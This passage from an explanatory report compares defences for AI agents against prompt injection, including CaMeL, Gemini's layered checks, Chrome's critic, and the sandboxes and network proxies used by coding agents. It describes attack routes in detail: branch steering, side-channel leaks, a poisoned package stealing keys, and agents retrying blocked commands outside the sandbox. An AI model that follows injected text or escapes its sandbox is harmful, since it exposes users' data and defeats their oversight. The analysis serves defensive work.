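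Later tests by other researchers found a much larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its policies off and four to six with them on. Garby and colleagues found that the policies halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks.

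All three papers present a rival system, so the researchers had little reason to get the best results from CaMeL. A benchmark may also count a task as failed if a policy blocks a step that a real user would have approved. Even so, the reruns with policies on and off suggest that most of the loss comes from the policies rather than from the separation of the two models.

The CaMeL paper does not claim to solve prompt injection. Users or administrators have to write and maintain the policies, and users have to answer requests for approval. The paper explicitly excludes attacks that affect only text, such as a document that produces a misleading summary. CaMeL also handles some ordinary requests badly, such as "read this email and, if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", because the email has to influence what the agent does.

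Information can also leak through side channels, which reveal a secret without copying it. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two of these against its own system. Garby and colleagues describe another, in which a program skips a step because the user's bank balance is high. CaMeL labels only the values that a step changes, so a skipped step leaves no label, but anyone who can see that it was skipped learns something about the balance. Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL retries a blocked program in a loop outside the interpreter, where CaMeL doesn't track information. Each block can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

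### What Google learned from attacking Gemini

Two months after CaMeL, Google DeepMind published a second study of prompt injection, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, four of whom had also worked on CaMeL, tested Gemini itself, without the safeguards that Google's products add.

In the test, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation, and the attacker tries to obtain a passport number from earlier in the conversation. Automated attack programs wrote injections and revised them based on the results. The best attack against an undefended Gemini 2.0 succeeded in over 70% of cases in every setting, and creating a very successful injection cost less than $10.

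Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. The strongest attack program's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6% in the email test, but only from 100% to 94.6% in the calendar test. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

Shi and colleagues also show that tests can easily overstate such progress. Injections written for Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5, but much of this improvement disappeared once the attack programs could adapt to the new model. The same happened with eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, including spotlighting and several classifiers. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence, an attack that adapted to the defence did at least as well as one that did not.

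In one of the eight defences, a separate model received the user's request and Gemini's response, but not the untrusted text, and judged whether the response was plausible. Google later built something similar for Chrome. Shi and colleagues describe the classifiers' results as middling overall, even against attacks that weren't designed to beat them.

Adding a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information, was much simpler and worked better. It cut the strongest attack's success rate in the calendar test to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. But such a warning could stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues conclude that training is necessary but should never be the only protection, and name CaMeL as a system-level defence that could complement it.

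### The June 2025 layers

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) appeared on 13 June. SC Media's *Google bolsters Gemini's defenses against prompt injection intrusions* lists the layers, which came on top of the training:

- classifiers that look for malicious instructions in content
- "security thought reinforcement", which reminds the model to keep to the user's task
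- removal of risky formatting and suspicious links
- a system for asking the user to confirm actions
- notices telling users that Google has blocked something

According to The Hacker News (2025), Google aimed to make attacks more difficult, expensive and complex. CaMeL has the more ambitious aim of making certain attacks impossible. Removing links closes one route by which data can leave, even if an attack has manipulated the model. None of the listed layers prevents the model that calls tools from reading the email.

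### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

In December 2025 Google described a defence for Chrome's agent, the User Alignment Critic, and related it directly to CaMeL. The critic is a separate Gemini model that checks each action the planning model proposes. It receives only metadata about the action, and no unfiltered web content. If the action does not serve the user's goal, the critic vetoes it and sends feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

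Parker writes that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design. Berschadski (2026) repeats the claim about CaMeL eight months later in *Future Mode Part 2*, a post for Chrome's business customers, and calls the critic a "secure gatekeeper".

The claim is fair, within limits. In both designs, a model that has not read the attacker's text has authority over what happens, so a web page can't instruct that model directly. Both designs also improve on a reviewer that reads everything the planner has read.

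In CaMeL the protected model writes the plan, whereas in Chrome it is a critic that can only approve or reject actions proposed by a planner that reads web pages. An attacker who controls the planner can keep proposing actions until one looks acceptable. The critic's information about each action also comes from the planner, which may be following the attacker, much as in Brave's design.

The critic also makes a judgement, whereas CaMeL's interpreter applies a rule. Narisetty and colleagues compare research systems that protect agents from outside the model, and observe that their designers learned not to let a model decide whether an action is allowed. These systems leave the final check on an action mainly to ordinary code, while in Chrome a model does much of the checking.

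The critic also seems to lack the information needed to catch a false address, since Google mentions no tags recording where a value came from. If a user asks the agent to order a part from a supplier, and a planted comment has replaced the supplier's web address with a lookalike, the critic would see an order for the right part. Agent Origin Sets limit which sites the agent can use, but admitting the lookalike site also depends on a judgement of relevance.

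Chrome does enforce some limits with code. It checks addresses that the model writes, and it asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. These limits don't come from CaMeL and would work with any planner.

### The stack Google described in November 2026

By November 2026, Google's agent ran in a cloud microVM, where it could browse the web, write and run code, and use connected apps. Google describes four further kinds of protection that act between the user's request and the result.

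Input classifiers scan search results, web pages, emails and files before they reach the planner. The planner then checks for injection itself as it reads.

Google's outbound link rules are deterministic. They restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or pass information to, whether or not anything has detected an attack. Google doesn't publish the rules, so it is unclear how they apply to an attacker's page on a well-known site.

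Policy Guardian checks shell commands, the scripts they refer to, and file edits before the agent carries them out. Ordinary rules quickly approve routine operations, and a language model judges ambiguous or risky ones against the user's request and the session history. Policy Guardian can block a command, ask the user, or send the planner feedback. Google presents it mainly as protection against an agent taking a dangerous shortcut after an earlier step fails, which can happen without an attacker.

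Action Safety Agent does the equivalent for websites and connected apps. Before an action that changes something, it compares the user's request, the steps so far and the exact details of the action. It asks for confirmation when the action would have a significant effect, even if the user has chosen "Always allow" for that tool or site. The agent resembles Chrome's critic, but Google doesn't say whether the agent is isolated from untrusted content. If the record of earlier steps includes text from emails or web pages, an attacker may be able to influence the agent more directly than they could influence the critic.

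Most of these defences are models checking other models. The firm boundaries are the virtual machine, the link rules and the rule-based part of Policy Guardian. Of these, only the link rules directly restrict what a stranger's email can make Gemini do with the user's private information.

### One poisoned email in both designs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find out from their email why their electricity bill was so high, and then write to the company about it. An attacker has sent an email that appears to come from the company. It gives a false customer service address and contains a hidden instruction to collect details from other emails and send them to an outside link.

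In Gemini, the classifiers may catch the email before the planner reads it. If they miss it, the planner may still ignore the instruction in it because of its training. If the planner follows it, it will try to open the attacker's link with the private details attached, and the link rules should block the request.

The false address is harder to stop. The user asked for a message to the company, and the planner has found an address that appears to belong to it. Action Safety Agent compares the request with the action and finds that they match. It may still ask for confirmation, since in Google's own example Gemini can draft but not send a message to the electricity company without supervision. But the user would then see a plausible address on a message they had requested.

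In CaMeL, the planner writes a program that searches for the company's emails, extracts the relevant information, finds an address and sends a message. The program has no step that opens a link, so the hidden instruction cannot make it open one. The second model may return the false address, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an email, so the policy blocks the message unless the user already trusts that address. When the policy blocks the message, CaMeL asks the user, who sees the same plausible address and could approve it.

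Both designs may therefore end by asking the user the same question. In CaMeL, code ensures that the question is asked, while in Gemini that depends partly on a model. CaMeL also records where the address came from, so a well-designed prompt could warn the user that it came from an email and not from their contacts.

Current models can fall for this kind of substitution. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) tested two Claude models against ten difficult attacks with Anthropic's safety classifiers on. Sonnet 5 fell for two, both emails from a lookalike sender, and sent a sales report to the impostor. Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task. That is a good result without isolation, but ten attacks are too few to rule out occasional failures.

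| | CaMeL | Chrome's agent | Gemini's cloud agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | A model that writes the whole program at the start | A model that chooses the next action as it reads | A model that can revise its approach as it reads |
| What the planner sees | The user's request and the tool descriptions | The request and web pages, including untrusted text | The request, and emails, pages and files that pass the classifiers |
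| What code enforces | The program's steps, and a policy on each tool call | Limits on addresses the model writes, and a prompt before listed sensitive sites | Outbound link rules, and rules for some commands |
| What a model decides | What the untrusted text contains | Whether an action serves the user's goal | Whether an action is risky and whether to ask the user |
| What is guaranteed | Untrusted text cannot add a tool call. Policies also restrict the values it supplies, apart from leaks through side channels. | Web pages cannot address the critic directly. An injection can still change the plan. | Gemini cannot use links that the rules forbid. An injection can still change the plan. |

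Gemini is much better at the first half of the task, tracing the high bill to its cause, because it chooses each step after seeing the result of the previous one. CaMeL's planner would have to predict which comparisons would be useful before seeing any statements.

### Extending CaMeL to computer use

That difficulty grows when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. The purpose of a tool called "send_email" is clear from its name, but a click may send money, close a window or open an advertisement, depending on what is under the pointer. CaMeL's policies have little to check in a click, and a planner that can't see the screen can't determine where to click.

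In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for every situation it can foresee, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. A separate model looks at the screen, answers the program's queries and finds the buttons. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

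Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. This figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. It appears to refer to 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, of which the protected version completed 62. With one attempt per task, it completed 31, or 28%. A user may not be able to retry a failed task, particularly if the agent has already changed something.

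The planner's program still fixes which actions are possible, but an attacker can influence which branch runs. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one demonstration, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because the program had a step for dismissing such notices. They tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first had seen, but attacks got past both checks. They had left out CaMeL's policies because clicks are hard to classify, so of CaMeL's defences, these attacks tested only the separation of the two models.

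SA-CUA, a system by Seip and colleagues, lets the planner see part of the screen. It hides everything on a page by default and reveals only the areas that fixed rules identify as the site operator's own, such as menus and buttons. Posts, messages and other areas that outsiders can change stay hidden, and the agent can't click or type in them.

SA-CUA can also check a value from a hidden area without asking the user. For an email address, it gets the expected address from the user's contacts, and ordinary code tests whether the two match. The attacker's text can't influence the expected value, so an attacker can make the check fail but can't get a value of their choice accepted. In the electricity example, this would reject the false address if the real one were in the user's contacts.

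Seip and colleagues compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and the design by Foerster and colleagues, using Qwen3.8-27B as the planner in all three. The attacks in the table presented a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed during attacks | Ordinary OSWorld tasks completed | Ordinary web tasks completed |
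|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected agent | 46.2% | 95.4% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 18.5% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 86.2% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA kept most of the agent's usefulness in the attack tests but only about half of it on ordinary tasks. Many of those tasks require acting on information that no other source can confirm. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a certain condition when only the seller's description shows whether it does. SA-CUA also used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching. It protects against manipulation but not disclosure, so the agent could still post private information publicly.

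### Attackers who adapt to the design

The zero attack success rates in these tests come from attacks that the testers fixed in advance. Model-level defences once had near-zero rates as well, but Narisetty and colleagues note that attackers who adapted to twelve such defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. They argue that nobody has yet tested CaMeL and similar systems as thoroughly.

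Narisetty and colleagues began with Progent, which uses code to check every tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules and can loosen them during the task, so they attacked that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. On a selection of AgentDojo tasks, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time against an unprotected agent and 4.2% against Progent. The adapted attack succeeded less often against Progent, at 2.6%.

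This is encouraging but weak evidence. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and faced only one adapted attack. The attack's harmless wording may also have made the agent less likely to follow it, which would lower the success rate even without Progent. Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds similar tools, and they describe the results as preliminary. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed during attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%.

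An attacker can't defeat CaMeL by writing a more persuasive injection, because the planner never reads it. The attacker has to supply a false value that the policies permit, exploit a side channel, or persuade the user to approve something. The leaks that Garby and colleagues found and the branch steering in computer use both rely on these methods. Attacks on Gemini's planner can still succeed through wording alone, unless a later layer stops the resulting action.

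Google tests its layers against changing attacks. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a private imitation of the web, with thousands of simulated sites, where engineers plant injections in text, images and the labels that screen readers use. The simulated sites appear to the agent under real addresses, because obviously artificial ones led the model to infer that it might be in a test. Parker writes that Chrome's engineers use attack success rates to judge every change to the defences. Neither his post nor Google's account of the November stack gives those rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often an injection gets past all the layers.

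## Coding agents: operating-system sandboxes and network limits

A coding agent reads and edits a project's files and runs commands to test the result. Many developers run such agents on their own computers, where a hijacked agent could reach whatever the developer can, including source code, saved passwords and the keys for logging in to other machines. Google's defenses for Gemini consist mostly of models checking other models. Vendors of coding agents rely much more on limits that ordinary code enforces, probably because firm limits also let the agent work with fewer interruptions.

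### Why the limit sits in the operating system

An agent's software can check a command before running it, for instance against a list the user has approved, but it checks only the command's text. A developer who approves "npm test", which runs a project's tests, approves whatever the test files contain. NVIDIA points out that the agent's software cannot see or control other programs that a command starts, and that attackers often use an approved tool to reach a restricted one.

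Every program opens files and network connections through the operating system, so the operating system can block access that a list of approved commands would miss. For this reason, the company behind Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, built a sandbox instead of writing ever more detailed lists, as Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains.

On a Mac, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, a part of macOS that runs a program under a written profile of what it may do. The profile also applies to any other program it starts. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Haugland (2026) notes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Chrome still depends on it. Cursor also considered containers, which would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines, which started too slowly and used too much memory.

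On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap, an open-source tool that gives a program a restricted view of the file system. Codex also uses seccomp, a Linux kernel feature that blocks risky requests to the operating system. Claude Code's seccomp filter is optional. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts access to files. Cursor built its own sandbox because no existing tool could hide files that a user has marked off-limits to the agent.

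Windows has been harder to sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on Windows unless the user installs it inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux within Windows. Cursor also uses WSL2, and Haugland explains that most of Windows' own isolation features were designed for browsers. OpenAI built a sandbox that runs directly on Windows. Its strongest form runs commands under separate low-privilege accounts and blocks their network traffic with firewall rules.

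When the sandbox is on, Claude Code runs a command in roughly this way, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025):

1. Claude proposes a command, such as one that runs the project's tests.
2. Claude Code starts the command inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, with rules based on the user's settings.
3. The operating system allows or refuses each attempt to open a file, whether by the command or by any program it starts. By default, they can write only in the project folder and a temporary folder.
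4. The command has no direct connection to the internet. It can only contact a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes traffic on.
5. The proxy compares the requested host name with the approved domains. If the domain is new, Claude Code asks the user.

The proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it cannot check what a command sends to an approved domain. It also relies on the host name that the command supplies, so Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination. An organisation that needs stricter checks can use a different proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic.

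Codex has a similar proxy, but OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that it is off by default. Commands normally have no network access. If the user turns on network access but not the proxy, commands can reach any address.

### A poisoned package and a developer's key

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a date-formatting library that an attacker has taken over. The library's installation script looks for the key that logs the developer in to the company's servers and tries to send it to the attacker. Training the model to resist prompt injections would make little difference, because the developer asked for the package and the attacker doesn't have to fool the model.

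If the sandbox restricts only file access, and the key is in a folder that commands cannot read, the script cannot steal the key. But it can still send out anything it can read, including the project's source code.

If the sandbox limits only the network, the script can read the key but cannot send it out directly. It can still change files elsewhere on the computer, including programs that will later run outside the sandbox with full network access. Anthropic gives this as the reason both limits are needed. With both in place, the script cannot send the key out or alter another program to do so.

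The default settings of all three products fall short of this, because their file limits mainly restrict writing. According to Anthropic's documentation from June 2026, sandboxed commands could read almost the entire computer, including the folders where developers usually keep server keys and cloud credentials. OpenAI says that Codex can by default read files almost anywhere but write only in the project folder. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists the folder with the user's server keys as always readable under the default setting.

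So with the default settings, the script can read the SSH key, and only the network limit prevents the theft. When Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, it wrote that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys", which is true only as long as the network limit holds.

The network limits also differ, which matters because installing a package requires a download. In Claude Code, the developer approves the domain of the package registry, and the installation script can then contact that registry but not the attacker's server. In Codex, the developer approves a command that needs the network, and the installation script runs as part of that command, so it probably gets the same access unless the developer has set rules for particular domains. The approval prompt would offer little protection, because the developer wants the package and expects a download.

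Cursor's sandbox launched without network access. By November 2026, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the default allowed nearly a hundred domains that developers commonly need, including package registries, GitHub and several cloud storage services. This avoids most prompts during an installation. But Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as GitHub's can give attackers a way to get stolen data out, since outsiders can have accounts there too. Claude Code, unlike Cursor, requires the user to approve such a domain first.

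Vendors leave file reading open because ordinary tools depend on it. Haugland writes that many commands need unexpected privileges even for basic building and testing. In October 2026 Cursor added a stricter setting, off by default, that lets commands read only the project, a list of approved paths and the system files that common tools need. In the folder with the server keys, they can read only the list of known servers. Claude Code and Codex also let users block chosen folders, and by October Claude Code had a separate setting for credentials. All these protections would defeat the script in the example, but the developer has to know about them and turn them on.

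Neither limit protects the project. The agent has to edit the code, so a malicious script running in the same folder can edit it too. OpenAI's *Permissions* advises caution with changes to scripts and build steps, because other tools or people may later run them outside the sandbox. All three products block writes to certain files that could run automatically or change the agent's settings. They can't block changes to ordinary source files, so someone would have to catch a backdoor there by reading the code.

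### The defaults in 2026

Google announced in *An important update* that Antigravity CLI would replace its command-line agent, Gemini CLI. Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026) reports that Antigravity CLI became available on 19 May and that Gemini CLI was to stop working on 18 June for individual users, both free and paying. Enterprise customers had a different timetable.

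The table shows the defaults that vendors documented between April and November 2026. The Antigravity CLI row relies on weaker evidence, a personal blog post by Vayghan titled *Understanding the Terminal Sandbox for AI Agents*. GitHub's documentation calls Copilot's coding agent the "cloud agent".

| Product | Mechanism | On by default? | Default network access for commands | What stays outside the boundary | How to lift it |
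|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap on Linux and WSL2 | No | With the sandbox on, none until the user approves a domain | File and web tools, local MCP servers, hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) | Exclude a command, or approve a retry outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code, cloud | A new virtual machine for each session | Yes | Package registries and other listed domains | Connected apps and GitHub traffic, which use separate routes | Choose full network access |
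| Codex, local | Seatbelt on Macs, bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, OpenAI's own sandbox on Windows | Yes | None | MCP servers, connected apps, browser control, approved exceptions | Approve a request, change the settings, or choose full access |
| Codex, cloud | A container that OpenAI manages | Yes | None once the agent starts | Setup scripts, which have internet access | Turn on internet access, with or without a domain list |
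| Cursor, local | Seatbelt on Macs, Landlock and seccomp on Linux, WSL2 on Windows | Yes, in the recommended mode | Nearly a hundred listed domains | MCP servers, web fetches, commands that need wider access | Choose "Run Everything", or have a command rerun outside |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | A firewall inside GitHub's automation service | Yes | GitHub, package registries and similar hosts | MCP servers and setup steps | A repository administrator or organisation owner disables the firewall |
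| Antigravity CLI | A sandbox for terminal commands | Apparently not | None when the sandbox is on | Unclear | Change a setting or start without the sandbox |

Among the local products, Claude Code is the clearest case of a sandbox that the user has to turn on. Anthropic's documentation does not explain this choice, but one possible reason is that developers who had not chosen the sandbox might mistake the failures it causes for faults in the agent. According to the documentation, Docker, which runs containers, does not work inside the sandbox. Google's cloud tool, GitHub's command-line tool and Terraform, which manages servers, may fail on Macs, and a common test runner needs an extra option.

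Anthropic suggests running the incompatible tools outside the sandbox, but the exceptions developers most need are among the most dangerous. Google's cloud tool can change a company's servers, and Docker can give a program control of the whole computer. Anthropic warns that a broad exception for Docker allows everything Docker can do.

Zed, the maker of another code editor, chose stricter defaults. Its sandbox covers the agent's terminal and its tool for fetching web pages, and by default it blocks all network requests and all writing outside the project. The agent can request a temporary exception, and the user sees which privilege it is requesting and why. The agent can't request write access to the folder where the version-control system Git keeps its data, because programs placed there could later run outside the sandbox.

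### How an agent leaves its sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers the shell commands that Claude runs. Claude's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead. The file-reading tool can still open a folder blocked in the sandbox settings unless a permission rule also blocks it, and the list of approved domains doesn't apply to the web-fetching tool. Local MCP servers have the user's full access.

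The sandbox can also be unexpectedly missing. If a required component isn't installed, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An administrator can make it refuse to start instead. Codex by default refuses to run a command if the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy.

When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, the user must approve the retry. In the mode that replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, the classifier decides. If the user has turned off all permission checks, the retry runs without approval. A rule that allows the command, such as one allowing all uses of a download tool, also allows it to run outside the sandbox. Cursor also lets its agent rerun a failed command outside the sandbox after a classifier has reviewed it.

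Retrying commands outside the sandbox weakens the deterministic control, because the model can propose leaving the sandbox and, in some modes, another model decides whether to allow it. An injected instruction could include a convincing reason to leave. Users can disable the retry in Claude Code so that only commands on their list of exceptions run outside the sandbox, but some legitimate commands will then fail.

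Copilot's firewall covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool. GitHub says sophisticated attacks may get past it and customers should not treat it as a comprehensive security solution. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the agent's pull request (its proposed code change) that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer can then spot a failed attempt to send data out.

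Anthropic advises against relying on the command sandbox alone when nobody is watching the agent. It recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate version of its sandbox that wraps the entire program, so that the boundary also covers MCP servers and file tools. A virtual machine gives the strongest separation, but Anthropic cautions that any setup with network access can leak data the agent can read.

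### Fewer prompts

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Haugland reported in February 2026 that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than agents without a sandbox.

The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the companies measured different products and may have counted interruptions differently. Anthropic doesn't say how many users it measured, over what period, or how the prompts break down by type. Its engineers may also use Claude Code differently than its customers do. Network access could explain some of the gap. Haugland notes that Cursor's sandboxed agents most often stopped because they needed the internet, which may be why Cursor later approved so many domains in advance.

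Both figures count interruptions, so they don't measure security; switching off every check would reduce prompts by 100%. Anthropic describes its reduction as safe but doesn't report how many attacks the sandbox stopped or how many harmful commands it let through. The vendors argue for sandboxes partly because users who see fewer prompts might read each one more carefully, but neither company measured this. The figures also don't show whether agents finished more of their tasks.

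In Cursor's internal benchmark, sandboxed agents at first often kept retrying a blocked command without changing anything. Cursor then changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command and, in some cases, to suggest requesting more access. Haugland reports a significant improvement in the benchmark results but gives no scores. The agents were evidently less useful at first partly because they weren't told why a command had failed, which a vendor can fix without loosening the sandbox.

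Even a sandbox that blocks some commands can therefore make an agent more convenient overall, because the user no longer has to approve the rest. Other kinds of isolation rarely have this advantage, and it probably explains much of the vendors' enthusiasm for sandboxes. But Cursor said in February 2026 that only a third of requests on supported platforms ran in its sandbox. That share has probably risen since May, when Cursor introduced its current recommended mode, which sandboxes commands where possible.

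OpenAI says its own staff cannot run Codex in the mode that removes the sandbox. The company's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI evidently finds having no network access, the default for customers, too restrictive for its own work.

### Keeping credentials off the cloud machine

When an agent runs on the vendor's computers, it cannot reach files on the developer's laptop. Cursor's cloud agents each have a dedicated machine and never ask for approval. The remaining risk is to the project and to any credentials the agent needs, such as a token for downloading and updating code on GitHub.

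According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex first runs a setup script that installs the project's dependencies with internet access. It removes the secrets that the user configured for setup before the agent starts work offline. An injected instruction therefore can't make the agent reveal those secrets.

This arrangement protects against a manipulated agent but not against every poisoned package. If the setup script installs the date library from the earlier example, the library's own script runs while the internet connection is open and any setup secrets are present. Copilot's firewall doesn't apply to its setup steps either.

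Users can give Codex internet access for the rest of the task. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, they can leave access unrestricted or limit it to a list of domains, and a ready-made list covers common dependencies. They can also restrict the types of web request the agent may make.

Anthropic keeps credentials outside the virtual machine that runs a Claude Code cloud session. The virtual machine holds only a limited substitute for the user's GitHub token. When Claude contacts GitHub, a proxy outside the machine checks the substitute and replaces it with the real token. Users can also store other keys this way. The proxy adds a key only after the request has left the virtual machine, and only for websites the user has listed.

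Claude can therefore use a key without seeing it. As with the login handoffs for remote browsers, an injected instruction cannot make Claude reveal the key but may still make it misuse the service, for example by deleting records. Anthropic warns, however, that any command in the session can read ordinary environment variables.

The GitHub proxy seems to have become less strict in one respect. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement, the proxy's checks included one that let Claude push code only to the configured branch (a separate line of development within a project). According to the documentation from November 2026, the proxy does not limit which branches Claude can update, and users are directed to GitHub's branch protection rules. Ordinary code also enforces those rules, but somebody has to set them up.

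### Settings that come with the project

Coding tools often read their settings from files in the project folder so that everyone on a team has the same setup. But developers also download projects from strangers. If a project's settings files can loosen the sandbox, a malicious author may be able to choose some of the sandbox's rules.

Anthropic tightened this boundary in 2026. Until version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could override a user's ban on retrying commands outside the sandbox, but the user's setting now takes precedence. In June, Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation that an organisation could not stop developers from adding commands to the list of sandbox exceptions. By October, Claude Code ignored exceptions in a project's files if an administrator had required the sandbox and disabled retries outside it.

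Other users have less protection because some of a project's sandbox settings still apply to them. Claude Code does not let a project's files turn off the file limits entirely. In Cursor, a project's settings replace the user's own on several points, including whether the agent may read outside the project without asking. Company policies and Cursor's built-in rules override both the project's and the user's settings.

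All three products stop sandboxed commands from editing the agent's main settings files, so an attack that starts during a session should not be able to loosen the rules that way. The remaining risk is a project that already contains unsafe settings when the user opens it. A product may ask whether the user trusts a folder before loading its settings, although vendors and security researchers disagree about how much a user accepts by agreeing.

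Local services can also let a sandboxed command affect things outside the sandbox. Anthropic compares letting a command communicate with Docker to giving it access to the host system. Codex blocks connections to local services by default, and OpenAI labels the setting that allows connections to all local services of one type "dangerous".

### Whether coding agents isolate information

A sandboxed coding agent, like the mail assistant in its virtual machine, still reads text written by strangers. Project documentation, comments and error messages enter the same context as the user's request.

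To reduce exposure to the web, Codex's search tool by default returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. An attacker's page has to be in the index before the agent can read it, and the agent reads it without contacting the attacker's server. OpenAI requires this cached mode for its own staff, but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted because the cache may contain injections. This is not a quarantine design, because the model that reads the results can also propose commands.

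None of the sandboxes labels data by origin. The operating system can block connections to unapproved domains, but it can't enforce a rule such as "never send this file to a site that a web page suggested", because it doesn't track which text led to the command.

A full quarantine would be particularly awkward for a coding agent. A planner can request a summary of an email without reading the email, but it can hardly fix a bug without reading source code or error messages. It also often has to follow instructions in the project's documentation, such as how to build and test the code. A vendor could have a separate model read web pages and return only short answers, but the agent would still have to read the project directly.

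A partial separation would help most with damage that a sandbox permits. Suppose text on a web page leads a coding agent to remove a check from the project's login code. The file is in the project folder, so the sandbox allows the edit, and the agent needs no network access to make it. The developer can still catch the change if they review the login file.

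## Confirmation prompts, and the automatic checks that replace them

Reviewing the login file is one of many checks that vendors leave to the user. The most common is the confirmation prompt, which vendors can add to almost any product, but its value depends on how people answer it. In August 2026 Anthropic decided that people answered these prompts so poorly that a classifier should do most of the checking in Claude Code.

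### What products ask about, and what triggers the question

A confirmation prompt can come from a fixed rule or from a model's judgement that an action is sensitive. The table gives examples from late 2025 to mid-2026. The evidence for Opera's Neon browser and The Browser Company's Dia browser is a summary by the security vendor Wiz, *Agentic Browser Security*.

| The user must confirm | Product | What triggers the prompt |
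|---|---|---|
| Opening banking, medical and similar sites | Gemini in Chrome | A fixed list |
| Signing in with a saved password | Gemini in Chrome | A fixed rule |
| Purchases, payments and messages | Gemini in Chrome | A model's judgement |
| Purchases and emails | Atlas's agent | Apparently the agent's own judgement |
| Form entries and drafts | Dia | Apparently a fixed rule |
| Transactions and downloads | Neon | Unclear |
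| Actions that a second model flags | Brave's agent | A model's judgement |
| Shell commands and file changes | Claude Code in manual mode | A fixed rule, with exceptions the user sets |
| Connections to new domains | Claude Code's sandbox | A fixed rule |

A fixed rule triggers the confirmation prompt however persuasive the web page is, but when a model decides whether to ask, an injection can suppress the prompt by making a payment look like a routine step. Parker's wording for Chrome reflects this difference. The agent "will require" confirmation before it opens a listed site, but it "will try to pause" before a purchase or a message. On a shop that isn't on the list, the user's protection therefore depends on the model.

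Fixed rules also trigger prompts for harmless actions. When Michael and Roesner tested ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, it requested approval for every action that needed a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. They concluded that commercial agents tend towards one of two extremes: frequent prompts, or a model that reviews actions with little transparency.

Atlas also had Watch Mode, which alerted the user when the agent was working on a sensitive site and required them to keep that tab active. If they switched to another tab, the agent paused. OpenAI compares watching the agent at a bank to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car, but an active tab doesn't show that the user is watching. The user also can't do anything else in the browser while the agent works, which removes much of the reason for having an agent and is probably why OpenAI limited Watch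 Mode to sensitive sites.

### How people answer

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, which is rarely a reason to reject a command that runs the tests.

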